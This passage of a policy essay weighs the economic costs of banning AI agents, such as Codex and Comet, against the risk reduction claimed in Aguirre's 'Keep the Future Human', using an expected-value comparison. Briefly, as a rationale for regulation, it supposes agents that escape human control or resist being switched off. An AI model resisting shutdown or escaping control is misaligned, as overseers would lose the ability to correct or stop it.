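In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits if we prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He says people have barely begun to use existing systems, and some of the most capable ones, such as those for speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow. He thinks medicine doesn't need an artificial biologist because human biologists would make great use of better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

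Aguirre's claim is plausible for the training cap, the rule he had in mind. Today's users would lose nothing immediately. The cap would rule out future systems, and nobody can yet measure that loss. Aguirre also expects AI companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised, which would replace part of what the cap ruled out.

The claim is much harder to defend for a broad services-only rule, which could take Codex away from more than 5 million weekly users. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that agents could automate work worth $2.9 trillion in the United States by 2030, and they give the same warning about hype and conflicts of interest as they do for McKinsey's survey. Even if the estimate is right, a ban would cost society less than $2.9 trillion, because people would go on doing most of the work. The loss would be the difference in value between having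 agents do the work and having people do it with permitted tools.

Revenue has the same limitation. If a ban removed Comet, its users would lose some time ordering their groceries themselves. The subscription price is only a rough guide to what that time is worth to them. For example, a programmer who pays $20 a month for a coding agent might value it at far more.

A supporter of the ban can also reply that a market's current size is no argument against a safety rule. Nearly every filling station sold leaded petrol before governments phased it out. Sales measure a product's value to its buyers but not its risk to everyone else. If agents could eventually escape human control, rapid growth is a reason to act early, because a ban becomes more disruptive as more companies reorganise their work around agents.

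Aguirre also argues that people can wait to build AGI until they know how to make it safe, with almost everyone still enjoying the benefits later, and that they may lose everything if they rush. The exceptions are people who would die before a delayed cure arrived, whom he acknowledges in his concession about diseases.

The reply is correct that revenue alone can't defeat a safety rule. The cost still matters, and it can be set against the reduction in risk. Suppose a rule costs *C* a year and lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*. On a simple comparison of expected values, the rule is worthwhile if

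Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the rule wiped out all of Anthropic's revenue, and that revenue measured the loss to society, the rule would cost $81 billion. To justify that cost, it would have to lower the annual probability of a catastrophe that destroys $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, by about one in 1,200, or 0.08 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk from advanced agents at 1% a year would accept the cost if the rule removed a tenth of that risk. Counting the deaths of billions of people as well as the lost output would make the required reduction far smaller.

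The dispute therefore depends on Δ*p*, the amount of risk that a particular prohibition removes. Banning systems that plan better than people and can resist being switched off could remove substantial risk, but banning deep research or Kosmos, which do little except write reports, would probably remove almost none. Aguirre's argument for waiting doesn't justify banning those two, because selling them doesn't speed up the development of superintelligence.
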